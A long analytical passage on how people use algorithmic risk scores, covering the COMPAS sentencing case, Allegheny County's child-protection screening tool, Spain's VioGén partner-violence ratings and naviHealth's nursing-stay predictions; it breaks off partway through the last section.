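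### State v. Loomis

Defendants who think a score misled a judge can appeal, and the most important ruling on such an appeal came from the Wisconsin Supreme Court in 2016. It concerned sentencing, where the judge has more to weigh than at a bail hearing. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent, both in connection with a drive-by shooting. His pre-sentence report included scores from COMPAS, the commercial tool, which rated him a high risk on all three scales. The judge mentioned those scores when he sentenced Loomis to six years in prison.

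Loomis argued that he couldn't check the score's accuracy because of the vendor's secrecy, that he had a right to be sentenced as an individual and not on the basis of a group of people like him, and that the tool used gender improperly. The court rejected all three arguments. It allowed judges to consider COMPAS, for example when deciding whether someone could safely serve a sentence in the community. But it said the score must not determine whether a person goes to prison or for how long, and that judges must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. This line is hard to draw because deciding that someone can't safely stay in the community usually means imprisoning them.

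The court also required every pre-sentence report with a COMPAS score to include written warnings for the judge. The warnings are that the vendor keeps its method secret, that the scores describe groups and can't identify a particular high-risk individual, that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, that some studies raise questions about whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk, and that its makers did not develop it for sentencing.

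The warning about minority offenders refers to a dispute that began the same year, when the news organization ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants high risk far more often than white defendants. The vendor replied that a high score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both claims can be true. Suppose half of one group reoffends and a fifth of another, with 1,000 people in each. A tool flags 60% of the reoffenders in both groups, and 60% of its flags are right in both. In the first group, it wrongly flags 200 of the 500 people who would not reoffend, or 40%. In the second, it wrongly flags 80 of 800, or 10%. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that, except in very unusual circumstances, no model can satisfy every measure of fairness when base rates differ. Judges read in the warning that studies "raise questions", but it does not explain this conflict.

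The other warnings have a similar weakness, since they urge caution without giving the size of the errors or the direction in which to adjust. A judge who takes them seriously could ignore the score, lower it slightly, or use it as before. If people are as poor at judging a score's quality as Green and Chen found, a general caution won't give them the skill. It also doesn't remove the pressure that Albright describes. If a judge gives probation to someone rated high risk and something goes wrong, the rating is still in the file, and a warning about validation studies would do little to protect the judge from angry voters.

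The requirement to give independent reasons is easy to meet because most criminal cases contain enough facts to justify a range of sentences. The judge in Loomis's case later said that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted this. He may well have been right, but neither he nor the court had a way to check. Researchers detected the influence of recommendations in Kentucky and Dane County only by comparing large numbers of decisions made with and without them, which a single defendant can't do on appeal.

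## Child-protection screening in Allegheny County

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, a predictive system scores families after someone reports that a child may be at risk. An official on a telephone hotline sees the score and decides whether the county will investigate. The bail studies offered little evidence about how officials respond to miscalculated scores. Allegheny County provides some, because a software fault displayed wrong scores during the tool's first year and the county let outside researchers study what happened.

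### From a phone call to a decision

Pennsylvania law requires counties to investigate reports of physical or sexual abuse, whatever the score. They can either investigate or close reports of truancy, a parent's drug use, or neglect, such as a teacher's report that a seven-year-old keeps coming to school hungry. These discretionary reports made up 11,751 of the 15,768 received in 2017, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019).

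The call screener takes down the teacher's account, adds the other people in the household and looks up what the county knows about them. According to *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022), the screener then assesses the risk and makes a recommendation before running the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, and a supervisor makes the final decision after reading all of this, including the score. This order probably helps, because the screener looks at the evidence before seeing the score.

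The tool uses more than 100 facts about each child in the report. They come from a county database that links 21 sources, including child-protection records, jail bookings and publicly funded mental health and drug treatment. Each child gets a score from 1 to 20, and the screen shows only the highest. The first version, in use from August 2016 to November 2018, predicted whether the child would go into foster care within two years if the county investigated, and whether someone would report the child again within two years if it didn't. Later versions predict only removal from the home. The first version had an AUC of about 0.70 for removals (the county had originally published a higher figure), and the second had 0.76, a little better than the pretrial tools.

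The county adopted the tool because screeners had trouble making sense of so many records in the time they had. When researchers scored old cases, they found that staff had investigated 48% of the lowest-risk reports, of which only 1% led to a removal within two years. Staff had also closed one in four of the highest-risk reports.

Reports with a removal score of 18 or more are screened in by default. The first version misleadingly labelled them "mandatory screen-in", although a supervisor could override the label by giving a written reason. The county chose the threshold to catch as many children as possible who were at heightened risk of fatal or near-fatal abuse. In November 2018 it added a second default, which closes low-scoring reports unless a supervisor intervenes. This default first covered scores below 11 where every child was at least 12, and by 2024 it covered scores up to 12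 where every child was at least 7 (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). When either default applies, staff see "high-risk protocol" or "low-risk protocol" instead of a number, and these labels combine the forecast with the county's choice of threshold.

While the first version was in use, staff investigated only 61% of the reports with the mandatory label. The county says this was partly because many of the children were older and the complaints about them didn't seem like abuse or neglect to the screeners. It concluded that the defaults had produced "only minimal additional concurrence with the model" and said in 2019 that it might take a stronger approach.

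Staff also bypassed the tool for a while without telling anyone. In late 2017, when they were short-staffed and facing more calls than usual, they began sorting reports into piles by how serious they sounded before running the score. Some reports in the "likely not serious" pile turned out a week or two later to have high scores. Because the software took time to run, overload led staff to rely more on their first impressions. In Aghion and Tirole's model, overload gives real authority to whoever makes the proposals, so one would expect busy staff to rely more on the software instead.

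### Removal as a stand-in for harm

The county wants to know which children will come to serious harm. It has no complete record of harm, so the tool predicts whether a judge will order a child removed from home, which the county does record. The removal order is a proxy, a measurable outcome that stands in for the one people care about, and using it causes errors that a better model can't fix.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 children will suffer serious harm unless someone steps in, and that judges will remove 80 of the 1,000 from their homes, including 60 who are in danger and 20 who are not. A model that predicted removal perfectly would flag all 80. It would wrongly flag 20 children and miss 40 who are in danger, yet an evaluation against removal records would find no errors.

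A model trained on a proxy can also reproduce an agency's habits. If the authorities remove children more readily from poor families than from rich ones when the danger is equal, the model will correctly learn that signs of poverty predict removal. Selective labels add to the problem. A removal normally follows an investigation, so there is no record of what investigators would have found in the families that the county did not investigate.

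The county replies that removals are "reasonably independent" of the agency, because a judge orders them after hearing lawyers for the parents, the child and the county. That is partly true, but the judge considers only families the agency has already investigated. The county's better evidence comes from hospital records, which the agency doesn't control. Of the children with a score of 20, 0.65% went to hospital for self-inflicted injury or suicide, compared with 0.03% of those with a score of 1. So the score tracks at least one serious kind of harm, but it is far from a forecast of that harm, since more than 99% of the top-scoring children had no such hospital visit.

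The prediction that someone would report the child again was a worse proxy. A neighbour can call the hotline for many reasons, and the county found that this prediction was less closely linked to serious abuse and neglect. The county also expected it to overrepresent Black children, because racial disproportion is greatest at the reporting stage. The county dropped the prediction in 2018.

The county describes the score inconsistently in public. One Allegheny County Department of Human Services web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, calls it an estimate of the likelihood of "a child experiencing harm within two years". Another of the department's pages with the same title describes it as a prediction of future involvement in child welfare, which is closer to what the model does. The difference matters to anyone who has to interpret a score of 19.

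### When the screen showed the wrong score

Some time after the launch, the county discovered that certain database queries were returning zero when the true value was higher, so the calculation could miss a family's history with child protection. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores from corrected data and compared them with the scores staff had seen. Most differences were small, but some were large enough to add or remove the mandatory label.

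The researchers first checked whether staff paid any attention to the tool, since people who ignore every score will also ignore the wrong ones. They used 11,802 discretionary reports from January 2015 to December 2017. The overall share that staff investigated stayed at about 45%, probably because the agency investigates as many families as it has people for. But staff changed which families they chose. Among cases whose correct score earned the mandatory label, the rate rose from 58% before the tool to 71% afterwards. (The score and the default arrived together, so this rise can't show which of them caused it, as Albright could in Kentucky.)

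The main test compared cases with similar displayed scores. If staff simply followed the score, they would investigate the same share of these cases whether or not the score was correct.

| What the screen showed | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| 11–15, when the correct score was higher | almost 60% |
| 11–15, when the correct score was the same or lower | about 30% |
| Mandatory label, all cases | 66% |
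| Mandatory label, shown by mistake | 57% |

Staff clearly noticed many of the scores that were too low but were worse at noticing scores that were too high. Outside the top range, a score that was too high made little visible difference to their decisions. Even in the top range, they investigated most of the families that were mistakenly given the mandatory label.

Staff overrode 43% of the mistaken labels and roughly a third of the correct ones, so they were only about 1.3 times as likely to override a mistaken label as a correct one. By the review formula in the first section, review at that ratio brings decisions closer to the correct labels only if at least about two in five labels are mistaken. This result is too harsh a measure of the staff, because a supervisor can have good reasons to close a report with a correctly calculated score of 18. But the figures show that staff could override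 many wrong labels without being very good at telling them apart from right ones.

Staff were able to notice the errors because they had heard, or could read, what the caller said, while most of the tool's inputs had nothing to do with the call. They could also open the county's records, where the correct history still appeared, and they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people who start the job with a score in front of them will develop the same skill. That question is more pressing now that the tool is ten years old.

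Later decisions suggest that the staff's suspicions were often right. Investigators never see the score. Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low and for 15% of the others. According to the county, over the whole life of the first version, investigators opened a case in 45% of the investigated reports with the mandatory label and in 35% of those with low scores. The difference is small for such different scores. A likely reason is that staff investigated low-scoring families mainly when the caller had described something worrying.

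Among cases that deserved the mandatory label, staff investigated about the same share however low the displayed score was. This is hard to reconcile with the 13-point rise in the rate when the tool arrived. Running the tool may have made staff read the records more closely, or there may have been too few badly wrong scores for a precise comparison.

The study is good evidence that people can catch mistakes in a score's inputs when the correct ones are on another screen, but much weaker evidence that they can catch mistaken forecasts. When the inputs are all correct and the prediction is still wrong, staff can't find the error by looking something up. They are then in the same position as the judges in the mid-Atlantic city, who did badly when they overrode their tool.

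### Staff, the score and race

The tool doesn't use race, but many of its inputs are correlated with it. Up to the end of 2017, 47% of Black children received a score of 15 or more, compared with 39% of white children. Cheng and colleagues estimated that if the county had let the tool decide alone and investigated every child in that range, the gap in investigation rates between Black and white children would have been 20 percentage points. The gap was 9 points when staff made the decisions using the tool.

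In April 2022 the county sent the team a corrected dataset. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) used it to redo all the calculations and published the results in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*.

| Share of children investigated | Black | White | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
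| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone, scores of 15 and over | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Tool alone, mandatory label only | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 |

Following the tool alone, with a cut-off of 15, would have meant investigating more children of both races than the staff did, which could explain part of the larger gap, but probably not all of it. Following only the mandatory labels would have meant far fewer investigations than the staff carried out, but still a wider gap.

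In the top two rows, staff with the tool had almost the same gap as staff without it, so the tool changed the disparity little in these years. The disparity that human review prevented would have occurred only under full automation, which the county says it has never intended.

The new data also reversed a finding about accuracy. In the first analysis, the tool alone was correct for 51.0% of children and staff using the tool were correct for 46.5%. In the second, the tool was correct for 48.4% and staff for 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think the data show which is more accurate. They also doubt that the comparison is fair, because it judges staff by how well they predict removals, which staff are not trying to do.

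The team also observed and interviewed call screeners, who considered the whole report and adjusted for what they saw as the tool's weaknesses. In a 2022 post about the study for the research group GroupLens, a team member describes a worker who checked criminal and medical records only for signs that the parents abused drugs. The worker said that a prison term from ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today." If Black parents are more likely to have old criminal records, partly because of how police and courts have treated them, ignoring those records narrows the racial gap whether or not the worker intends it.

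Screeners consider whether a report describes a child who needs help now, while the tool estimates the chance that the child will be removed from home within two years. County managers want screeners to pay more attention to long-term risk, and they describe this as a slow change of culture. At the screeners' request, however, the second version of the tool took account of the current allegation, which the designers had originally left out.

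According to the county's research review, a companion study, *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022), found that screeners did not know which data went into the score or how much each item counted. Some reran the tool with slightly altered data to try to find out. Some felt pressure to follow the score or were reluctant to do the extra work needed to disagree with it.

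The county credits the tool with reducing racial disparities. Its review cites a 2023 paper by Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, which found that the racial gap in investigations among the highest-risk reports fell from 10.6 points to 1.8. This finding is consistent with the table above because the paper covers only the highest scores and includes a later version of the tool. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024) lists the paper among "independent studies", although Vaithianathan led the team that built the tool and Putnam-Hornstein was a member. The evaluation that the county commissioned from Stanford University estimated that the tool and the policy changes around it closed 32% of the gap in investigations, but the estimate was not statistically significant.

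A narrower gap in investigation rates between groups may not be an improvement. If children in one group really are in more danger, equal rates leave some of them unprotected. Cheng and colleagues accept this, but the problem is very hard to resolve because there is no direct measure of danger.

### A randomized trial in Colorado

Most of the Allegheny evidence compares the years before the tool with the years after it, which can be misleading because other things changed too. In the Stanford evaluation, the share of investigated discretionary reports that led to an open case fell by 20% after the tool arrived. But it also fell by 18.4% for abuse reports, which the county has to investigate whatever the score, so the tool did not cause most of the drop. The later period also included the first year of the pandemic.

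Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, avoided this problem with a randomized trial of a similar tool in Larimer County, Colorado. They compared screening decisions that child-protection staff made with and without access to the score. According to the Allegheny department's summary, access to the tool cut the Black–white gap in investigations by half and the gap in hospital stays for child injuries by 56%, both statistically significant reductions. The hospital result is important because it measures harm to children directly and doesn't depend on what the agency chose to do. But a smaller gap between Black and white children doesn't by itself show how many injuries the tool prevented.

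The change in investigations was clearest among Black children with low scores. Grimon and Mills suggest that a low score let workers compare a Black child with other low-risk children, when they might otherwise have judged the child partly by a stereotype. In that case, workers used the score to inform their own judgment rather than simply obeying it. The researchers found no disparities in investigations by gender, ethnicity or socioeconomic status. They caution that staff elsewhere, with other training and beliefs, might respond differently.

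According to the Allegheny review, Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman found in another Colorado trial that staff relied less on the algorithm when they had better information from other sources. The tool also reduced the time staff took to handle each report by about 5%. Both results fit the pattern in Allegheny County, where staff used the score without treating it as an instruction.

### What families can't see

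Only call screeners and their supervisors can see the score. The county withholds it from investigators and courts, which keeps it from influencing later decisions about the family. In a survey for the county, nearly three-quarters of screeners said they occasionally saw a score that seemed inaccurate. Screeners can report such scores, but the restriction on access prevents parents from learning the score or pointing out that a record behind it is out of date.

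The county's answer relies on two ethicists it consulted, who argue that any system will investigate some of the wrong families, so the fair test is whether the tool does this less often than the old practice did. This is a reasonable point about error rates, and parents presumably had no way to contest a screener's private impression before 2016 either. But it gives a wrongly flagged parent no grounds to contest the flag. Supervisors also have to write down a reason, which the county then reviews, only when they override the default. Like the judges in Albright's model, a supervisor worried about blame therefore has a reason to accept the default.

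Critics also object that poverty and disability enter the score through public-service records. Data about publicly funded treatment include a parent who uses a county clinic but not one who pays privately for therapy. The county replies that using a service doesn't always raise the score, and that receiving public benefits lowered it for 45% of families. This defence is weaker than it sounds, because benefits did not lower the score for the other 55%.

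The second version dropped benefits data and most mental health and drug treatment records. This removed much of what critics had complained about, but the county gave technical reasons. The benefits data no longer matched the older data used to build the model, and the treatment records varied too much over time. Jail, juvenile probation and child-protection records stayed in. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that, among cases that merited the mandatory label, staff were no more likely to investigate in poorer neighbourhoods. But that result concerns how staff treated families with high scores, and the objection is about which families get them.

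Some people reject the whole approach. The county's review describes seven discussion groups in which 35 parents, lawyers, social workers and others gave mostly negative opinions. Some thought the money would do more good if the county gave it to families. (Developing and evaluating the first version cost about $1.2 million.) The review says these concerns "did not appear justified" and that participants had not seen the evidence on racial gaps. That evidence is relevant to the fear of bias but not to whether families should get the money.

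### Where the tool stands in 2026

The county still uses the tool and says on its web page that it has helped other places decide whether to adopt a similar one. In 2019 officials planned to explore showing the score to investigators, but as of 2024 investigators and caseworkers still did not see it.

*The Number That Knocks* (PMC Intelligence Desk, 2026) reports that a federal inquiry into possible disability discrimination has been open since 2022 and has produced no public findings. The article appeared in an advocacy newsletter hostile to such tools, so it is a weak source for the state of a government investigation. The county's page describes its evaluations and ethical review but doesn't mention an inquiry.

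The same article reports that the US Department of Health and Human Services is offering up to ten grants of $400,000 to $600,000 to child-welfare agencies that want to pilot predictive analytics, including for hotline decisions. Applications closed on 13 July 2026, and the department expected to make the awards around 30 September. It plans further rounds in 2027 and 2028.

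## Police risk ratings for partner violence in Spain

When a woman in Spain reports violence by her partner or ex-partner, a system called VioGén rates the risk that he will attack her again, and the rating determines how much protection the police give her. Police officers can raise the rating but not lower it, whereas supervisors in Allegheny County can override their tool in either direction. The Interior Ministry launched VioGén in 2007, and police have since used it for more than eight million assessments, according to El Periódico's *Violencia digital o agresiones a embarazadas* (2026). The errors that make the news are low ratings for women whose partners later killed them.

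### From a complaint to a level of protection

The current rules are in a protocol issued by the Interior Ministry's security department, the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad (2025). Suppose a woman tells an officer that her ex-boyfriend has hit her and is threatening her by phone. The officer opens a case and fills in a form listing risk indicators, marking each one "yes", "no" or "don't know". The woman never fills in the form herself. Molina Sánchez (2026), in *Violencia de género y omisión administrativa*, says officers should base the answers on an interview with her and on other sources, such as witnesses, medical reports and criminal records.

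Before the woman leaves the police station, the software combines the answers and assigns a risk level of low, medium, high or extreme. Each level comes with protective measures that the police must apply immediately. The judge who decides whether to issue a restraining order also receives the level but isn't bound by it. If nothing further happens, officers repeat the assessment with a second form, at intervals that depend on the level.

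| Level | Officers must reassess within |
|---|---|
| Extreme | 72 hours |
| High | 7 days |
| Medium | 30 days |
| Low, with court measures in force | 60 days |
| Low, without court measures | 90 days |

Under the protocol, the formula doesn't learn from new cases and its cut-offs stay fixed while it runs. In that respect it resembles the Public Safety Assessment more than a modern machine learning system.

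### Officers can only raise the level

After any assessment, officers may raise the risk level if they see signs of danger that the form's indicators don't cover, but the protocol gives them no matching power to lower it. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance*, a 2026 paper on documenting the risks of such systems, presents the power to raise the level as a safeguard against ambiguous questions and badly timed interviews.

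An override under this rule can correct a false negative or create a false positive, but it can't create a false negative. The ministry has in effect decided that overlooking a woman in danger is worse than protecting one who would have been safe. Few people would disagree, but protection takes police time. Madrid averages one protection officer for every 100 women, according to the regional government. An officer who raises a woman's rating from low to high has to reassess her within a week instead of two or three months, which may leave less time for other women's cases.

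Officers can also change the risk level without an override. They may redo the initial form as often as necessary, for up to 72 hours, to replace "don't know" answers with better information before the final version goes to the judge. But an officer who thinks the level is wrong could also reconsider a doubtful answer and so raise or lower the level, and no count of overrides would include the change. Officers therefore have more authority over the level in practice than the override rule suggests.

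### What near-total acceptance would show

Victoria Rosell, a judge, warns that dependence on VioGén's algorithms may be clouding human judgement, according to El Periódico de Ceuta's *Repunte de crímenes machistas en 2026* (2026). If officers kept the automatic risk level in 95 of every 100 cases, they would be overriding the tool far less often than the US judges in the bail studies did. That would seem to support her warning and suggest that Spanish officers follow the computer blindly.

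The same figure could also mean that officers agree with the rating. Unlike a bail judge, who receives a score that someone else has worked out, a Spanish officer has just interviewed the woman and supplied every answer. Because the formula adds up the officer's observations, its rating will often match the officer's conclusion.

The acceptance rate also overstates how often officers agree with the system, because they can raise a risk level but not lower it. Suppose that in 100 cases, officers would have chosen the same level as the system in 75, a higher one in 5 and a lower one in 20. They can change the level only in the 5 cases where they want a higher one, so the acceptance rate is 95% even though they agree with the system in only 75% of cases.

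Because officers accept nearly all the automatic ratings, a mistake in the formula will usually leave a woman with the wrong rating, whether officers agree with the system or defer to it. To find out which they are doing, the ministry could ask a sample of officers to write down their own rating before they see the automatic one. If the two usually match, officers mostly agree with the system. If the two often differ and officers still keep the automatic level when they are free to raise it, they are deferring.

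Researchers could also give officers test files in which some levels are deliberately too low. A software fault in Allegheny County created the same situation by accident. Officers who check the levels should raise the wrong ones much more often than the right ones. Records of changed answers would help too. Later attacks are harder to interpret, because a raised level brings more protection, which may prevent the attack that would have shown the officer was right.

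Martínez, García and colleagues complain in *Policía predictiva* that a lack of transparency and scarce data prevent researchers outside the ministry from detecting problems or proposing improvements.

### Low ratings and killings

Morondo Taramundi traces public alarm about VioGén to the large number of murdered women whom it had rated at medium or low risk. According to Infobae's *La mitad de las víctimas de violencia de género en Madrid estaban* (2026), partners or ex-partners killed eight women in the Madrid region in 2025, four of whom were in VioGén, all rated low risk. The region has 12,851 active cases, of which only 132, or about 1%, are rated high or extreme risk. Those two levels trigger permanent police surveillance.

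The figures can't establish the regional minister for justice's conclusion that "the system's algorithms don't work". Only 132 women are at the top two levels, so even if they were 20 times as likely to be killed as everyone else, we would expect fewer than one killing a year among them. Surveillance may also have kept some of them alive.

Across Spain, partners or ex-partners killed 49 women in 2025, and about 30% of the victims were in VioGén, according to El Español's *A Tulia debían llamarla cada 30 días con VioGén por su seguridad* (2026). Elia (2026), in *VioGén vigila 107.000 casos y arrastra fallos de protección*, reports 106,992 active cases. These figures imply about 15 killings a year, or roughly one for every 7,000 active cases, a far lower base rate than for any outcome in the bail studies.

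The table below shows how this affects a good score in a hypothetical group of 100,000 women, 15 of whom would be killed within a year unless the police stepped in.

| Share of women in the top group | Their risk compared with the rest | Killings in the top group | Killings in the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 times | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| 1% | 99 times | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 10% | 20 times | 10.3 | 4.7 |

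Even if women in the top 1% of risk scores were 20 times as likely to be killed as everyone else, about five in six of the women killed would be outside that group. For the group to include half of the women killed, its members would have to be at 99 times the risk of everyone else. The police could instead enlarge the top group to 10%, but they would then have to watch 10,000 women to protect about ten who would otherwise die, assuming the surveillance always worked.

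Counting the low-rated women who were later killed is therefore a poor test of the formula. A better test would compare how often women at each risk level suffer new attacks, allowing for the protection they received. New attacks are also closer to what VioGén is built to predict, although since 2019 it has separately flagged cases that could turn lethal. Martínez and colleagues cite a 2019 study by López-Ossorio and others as evidence that using VioGén reduces repeat violence. Juan José López Ossorio heads gender-violence research at the ministry's security department, which is a good reason to let outsiders repeat the work, though it doesn't make the finding wrong.

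Some killings have causes other than a bad forecast. El Español reports that of the 16 women killed by April 2026, seven were in VioGén, and six of those seven had court protection in force. One was Tulia, a 64-year-old woman in Córdoba whom the system had rated at medium risk. A judge had ordered her ex-husband to stay 500 metres away, and she had declined a police escort. He killed her an hour before the court hearing. A higher rating might have helped, but the authorities already knew that he was dangerous.

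### Who paid for a low rating

The main ruling on the state's liability for a low rating concerns a woman called Raquel in the published text. *La responsabilidad patrimonial del Estado por defectuoso control de la valoración* (Magro Servet, 2021) reproduces much of the ruling. On 17 September 2016 Raquel reported her husband to the Guardia Civil, a national police force, in Sanlúcar la Mayor, near Seville. She said he had punched her and forced her to have sex. A medical report recorded scratches on her neck and a bruise under one eye. VioGén rated her case "no apreciado", then the lowest level, which meant it had detected no particular risk. A judge refused a protection order.

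Five days after the complaint, her husband walked into a municipal office where staff were interviewing her about the abuse. She shook, wept and wet herself. The staff were in contact with the Guardia Civil, but nobody raised the rating. He killed her about a month after the complaint.

Her parents and her two young sons claimed compensation from the state. The Council of State, which advises the government, recommended rejecting the claim because the police assessment had not caused the killing. A dissenting member called the assessment negligent. The officers had not looked for witnesses among the neighbours or checked a report that the husband had once tried to kill his first wife in the Dominican Republic. The dissenter argued that a proper investigation would have led to a rating of high or extreme.

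On 30 September 2020 the Audiencia Nacional, a court that hears claims against the central government, sided with the family. It did not rule on the judge's refusal, because Spanish law has a separate procedure for judicial error. It accepted that the police had formally followed the protocol and that their rating did not bind the judge. But the rating gave the judge specialized information about the danger, and the police already had enough evidence to justify more protection. The court held that the police had missed a real risk and that recognizing it might have prevented the murder.

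The court ordered the Interior Ministry to pay €20,000 to each parent and €70,000 to each son, €180,000 in all. This was less than half what the family had asked for, partly because the police had contributed to the death only indirectly.

Estévez Mendoza, in *Inteligencia artificial y violencia contra las mujeres*, calls it a case of "calculation error". In the passages Magro Servet quotes, however, the court criticizes the investigation and the lack of follow-up and doesn't examine how the software weighed the answers. The dissenting judge didn't find the completed forms in the file. Without them, it's hard to tell whether the error came from the formula or from the information officers entered.

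Some of the reasoning also relies on hindsight. The dissenter treated the killing itself as proof that the rating was wrong. That doesn't hold as a general rule, because a few women whose risk really is low will still be killed. The evidence that officers had and didn't follow up is a much better ground for liability.

The state can also be liable when a court is at fault. In *Sentencia nº 1263/2018* (2018), Spain's Supreme Court awarded €600,000 to a woman whose ex-partner had killed their daughter during an unsupervised visit that a court had set up.

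Families usually struggle to prove that better protection would have prevented the attack. Molina Sánchez proposes that the state compensate them for the lost chance of preventing it. If the harm is worth €300,000 and proper protection would have had a 40% chance of preventing it, the state would pay €120,000. It would pay nothing if the chance was below 10% and the full amount if it was above 75%. This is fairer than paying all or nothing, but it requires a good estimate of how much each level of protection reduces attacks.

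She would also make the state justify the rating, because the state holds the records. In practice, she writes, victims receive only their risk level and a general description of the system. The 2025 protocol goes a little further and requires officers to tell each woman the most important indicators in her case.

### VioGén 2

The ministry introduced a new platform, VioGén 2, in October 2024, and its protocol took effect in mid-2025. The new system removed the "no apreciado" level, which Raquel had received, so the lowest rating is now "low". The ministry explained that the old name suggested there was no risk, although some women with that rating later suffered serious attacks. The new name is less misleading, but changing it doesn't make the predictions more accurate.

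According to El Español, VioGén 2 also connects 11 court and prison databases and warns officers about men who have abused previous partners. Police can open a case without a complaint from the woman, and such cases now make up 25% to 30% of new ones.

Police still use the pre-VioGén 2 version of the initial questionnaire, according to Molina Sánchez. The ministry planned a deeper revision for 2026, with new indicators for digital violence, attempted strangulation, attacks during pregnancy and threats to kill the children. López Ossorio calls strangulation the main indicator of lethal violence once there has been physical violence, so adding it could matter a good deal.

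Belén Crego, the police commissioner responsible for the system, calls the move to VioGén 2 "very positive" because it makes case management faster. Bolaños (2026) reports in *Las unidades de valoración de víctimas de violencia de género están saturadas* that a specialist prosecutor also considers it a "good" tool. Both know the system well, but their opinions don't show whether its ratings have become more accurate.

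### The ministry and its critics

The ministry defends VioGén by saying that it "is not infallible and zero risk does not exist". The arithmetic supports this, but it would support the same claim about a bad system. The ministry also says that it continually recalibrates the forms, and a board regularly reviews fatal cases. La Voz de Galicia's *Bajo la lupa el sistema de protección VioGén, que ampliará sus indicadores* (2026) reports that Crego points to a fall of more than 20% in killings since official counts began. VioGén may well have contributed, but Spain also passed a major law against gender violence in 2004, so we can't tell from the fall how much the ratings contributed.

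*Machine learning for risk assessment in gender-based crime*, a 2021 paper that used VioGén data, put the number of active cases at around 60,000. Critics point out that seven of the 16 women killed in 2026 as of April, or 44%, were in the system, compared with about 30% in 2025. The increase is worrying, but the numbers are small. The share could also rise without protection getting worse, because as the system covers more of the women in danger, it will also include more of those who are killed.

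The complaint about secrecy is harder to answer. Juezas y Jueces para la Democracia's *Boletín Violencia de Género* (2025), the bulletin of a judges' association, questions the system's transparency and reliability and warns that it may reproduce institutional bias. Rosell also says that the design of the questionnaires isn't always transparent. She suggests raising the risk level automatically when a man under a restraining order gets visits with his children, because handovers bring the parents back into contact. The ministry could check its own records to see whether attacks become more common after such visits begin.

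## Length-of-stay predictions in US health insurance

naviHealth, a company that manages nursing care for US health insurers, uses a computer to predict how many days a patient will need in a nursing facility. The prediction influences when the insurer stops paying. Staff could depart from it, much as Spanish police officers may raise a VioGén rating whenever they see a reason to. But former naviHealth employees say that departing from the prediction too often put their jobs at risk. A company spokesman told KFF Health News in 2023 that the predictions "are estimates only", and the company says that doctors make every decision to deny care.

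Much of the evidence comes from four articles that Casey Ross and Bob Herman published in 2023 in the health news outlet STAT. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page reproduces them. Ross and Herman relied on internal documents and on interviews with current and former employees, most of them anonymous. NaviHealth belongs to UnitedHealth Group, which owns the largest US health insurer, but it also works for competitors such as Humana.

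### How nH Predict works

A program called nH Predict makes the prediction. A naviHealth case manager enters the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and other medical problems, and answers questions such as how much trouble the patient has eating with a spoon. The program then finds similar people in a database of six million past patients and uses their records to estimate how much therapy the patient will need, how long the stay will last and on what date it should end. In a case Ross and Herman describe, it predicted a 17-day stay for a man in his 80s with a broken shoulder, heart failure, kidney disease, diabetes and trouble swallowing.

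When the articles appeared, naviHealth had not disclosed exactly who was in the database and could not cite any peer-reviewed study of the program's accuracy. Experts told STAT that the estimate reflects an average, which makes it a poor deadline. If similar patients needed 17 days on average, roughly half of them probably needed longer. The biostatistician Ruth Etzioni adds that patients' conditions often change suddenly during recovery, so nobody can know on arrival how recovery will go.

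Past stays are also a poor measure of what patients needed. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies bias in algorithms, points out that people leave nursing homes for reasons such as running out of money or having family to look after them. Length of stay is only a proxy for need, much as removal from home is a proxy for harm in Allegheny County. A model trained on these records could predict that badly insured patients need less care.

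The proxy can also hide the program's mistakes. Suppose it predicts 17 days for a woman who needs 25, and the insurer stops paying on day 17. If she can't afford to stay, she goes home, and her recorded stay is 17 days, so the prediction looks exactly right. If her record enters the database, it will also shorten the estimates for similar patients. In the bail studies, detaining defendants hid what they would have done if released, whereas here stopping payment can make the outcome match the forecast.

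### From a prediction to the end of payment

Medicare is the federal health insurance program for Americans aged 65 and over. More than half of those eligible now choose Medicare Advantage, in which a private insurer receives a fixed amount per member and must cover at least what traditional Medicare covers. That includes up to 100 days in a skilled nursing facility after a hospital stay, as long as the patient still needs skilled care such as daily therapy or intravenous drugs.

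The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a majority staff report, puts the average cost of a nursing facility stay at about $14,650 in 2022. Thirty days of health care visits at home cost about $1,907. An insurer paid a fixed amount per member therefore gains when patients go home sooner. A 2022 paper by executives at naviHealth's parent company reported average savings of more than 20% per episode of care.

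Going home sooner isn't necessarily bad for patients. Nursing homes used to profit from keeping people as long as possible, and most patients would rather be at home, where they are less likely to catch an infection. Some studies cited in the Senate report found that Medicare Advantage patients did as well as patients in traditional Medicare, or better, with less of this care, though research comparing the two groups mostly uses data from 2018 or earlier. The dispute is about how the insurer decides which patients are ready to leave.

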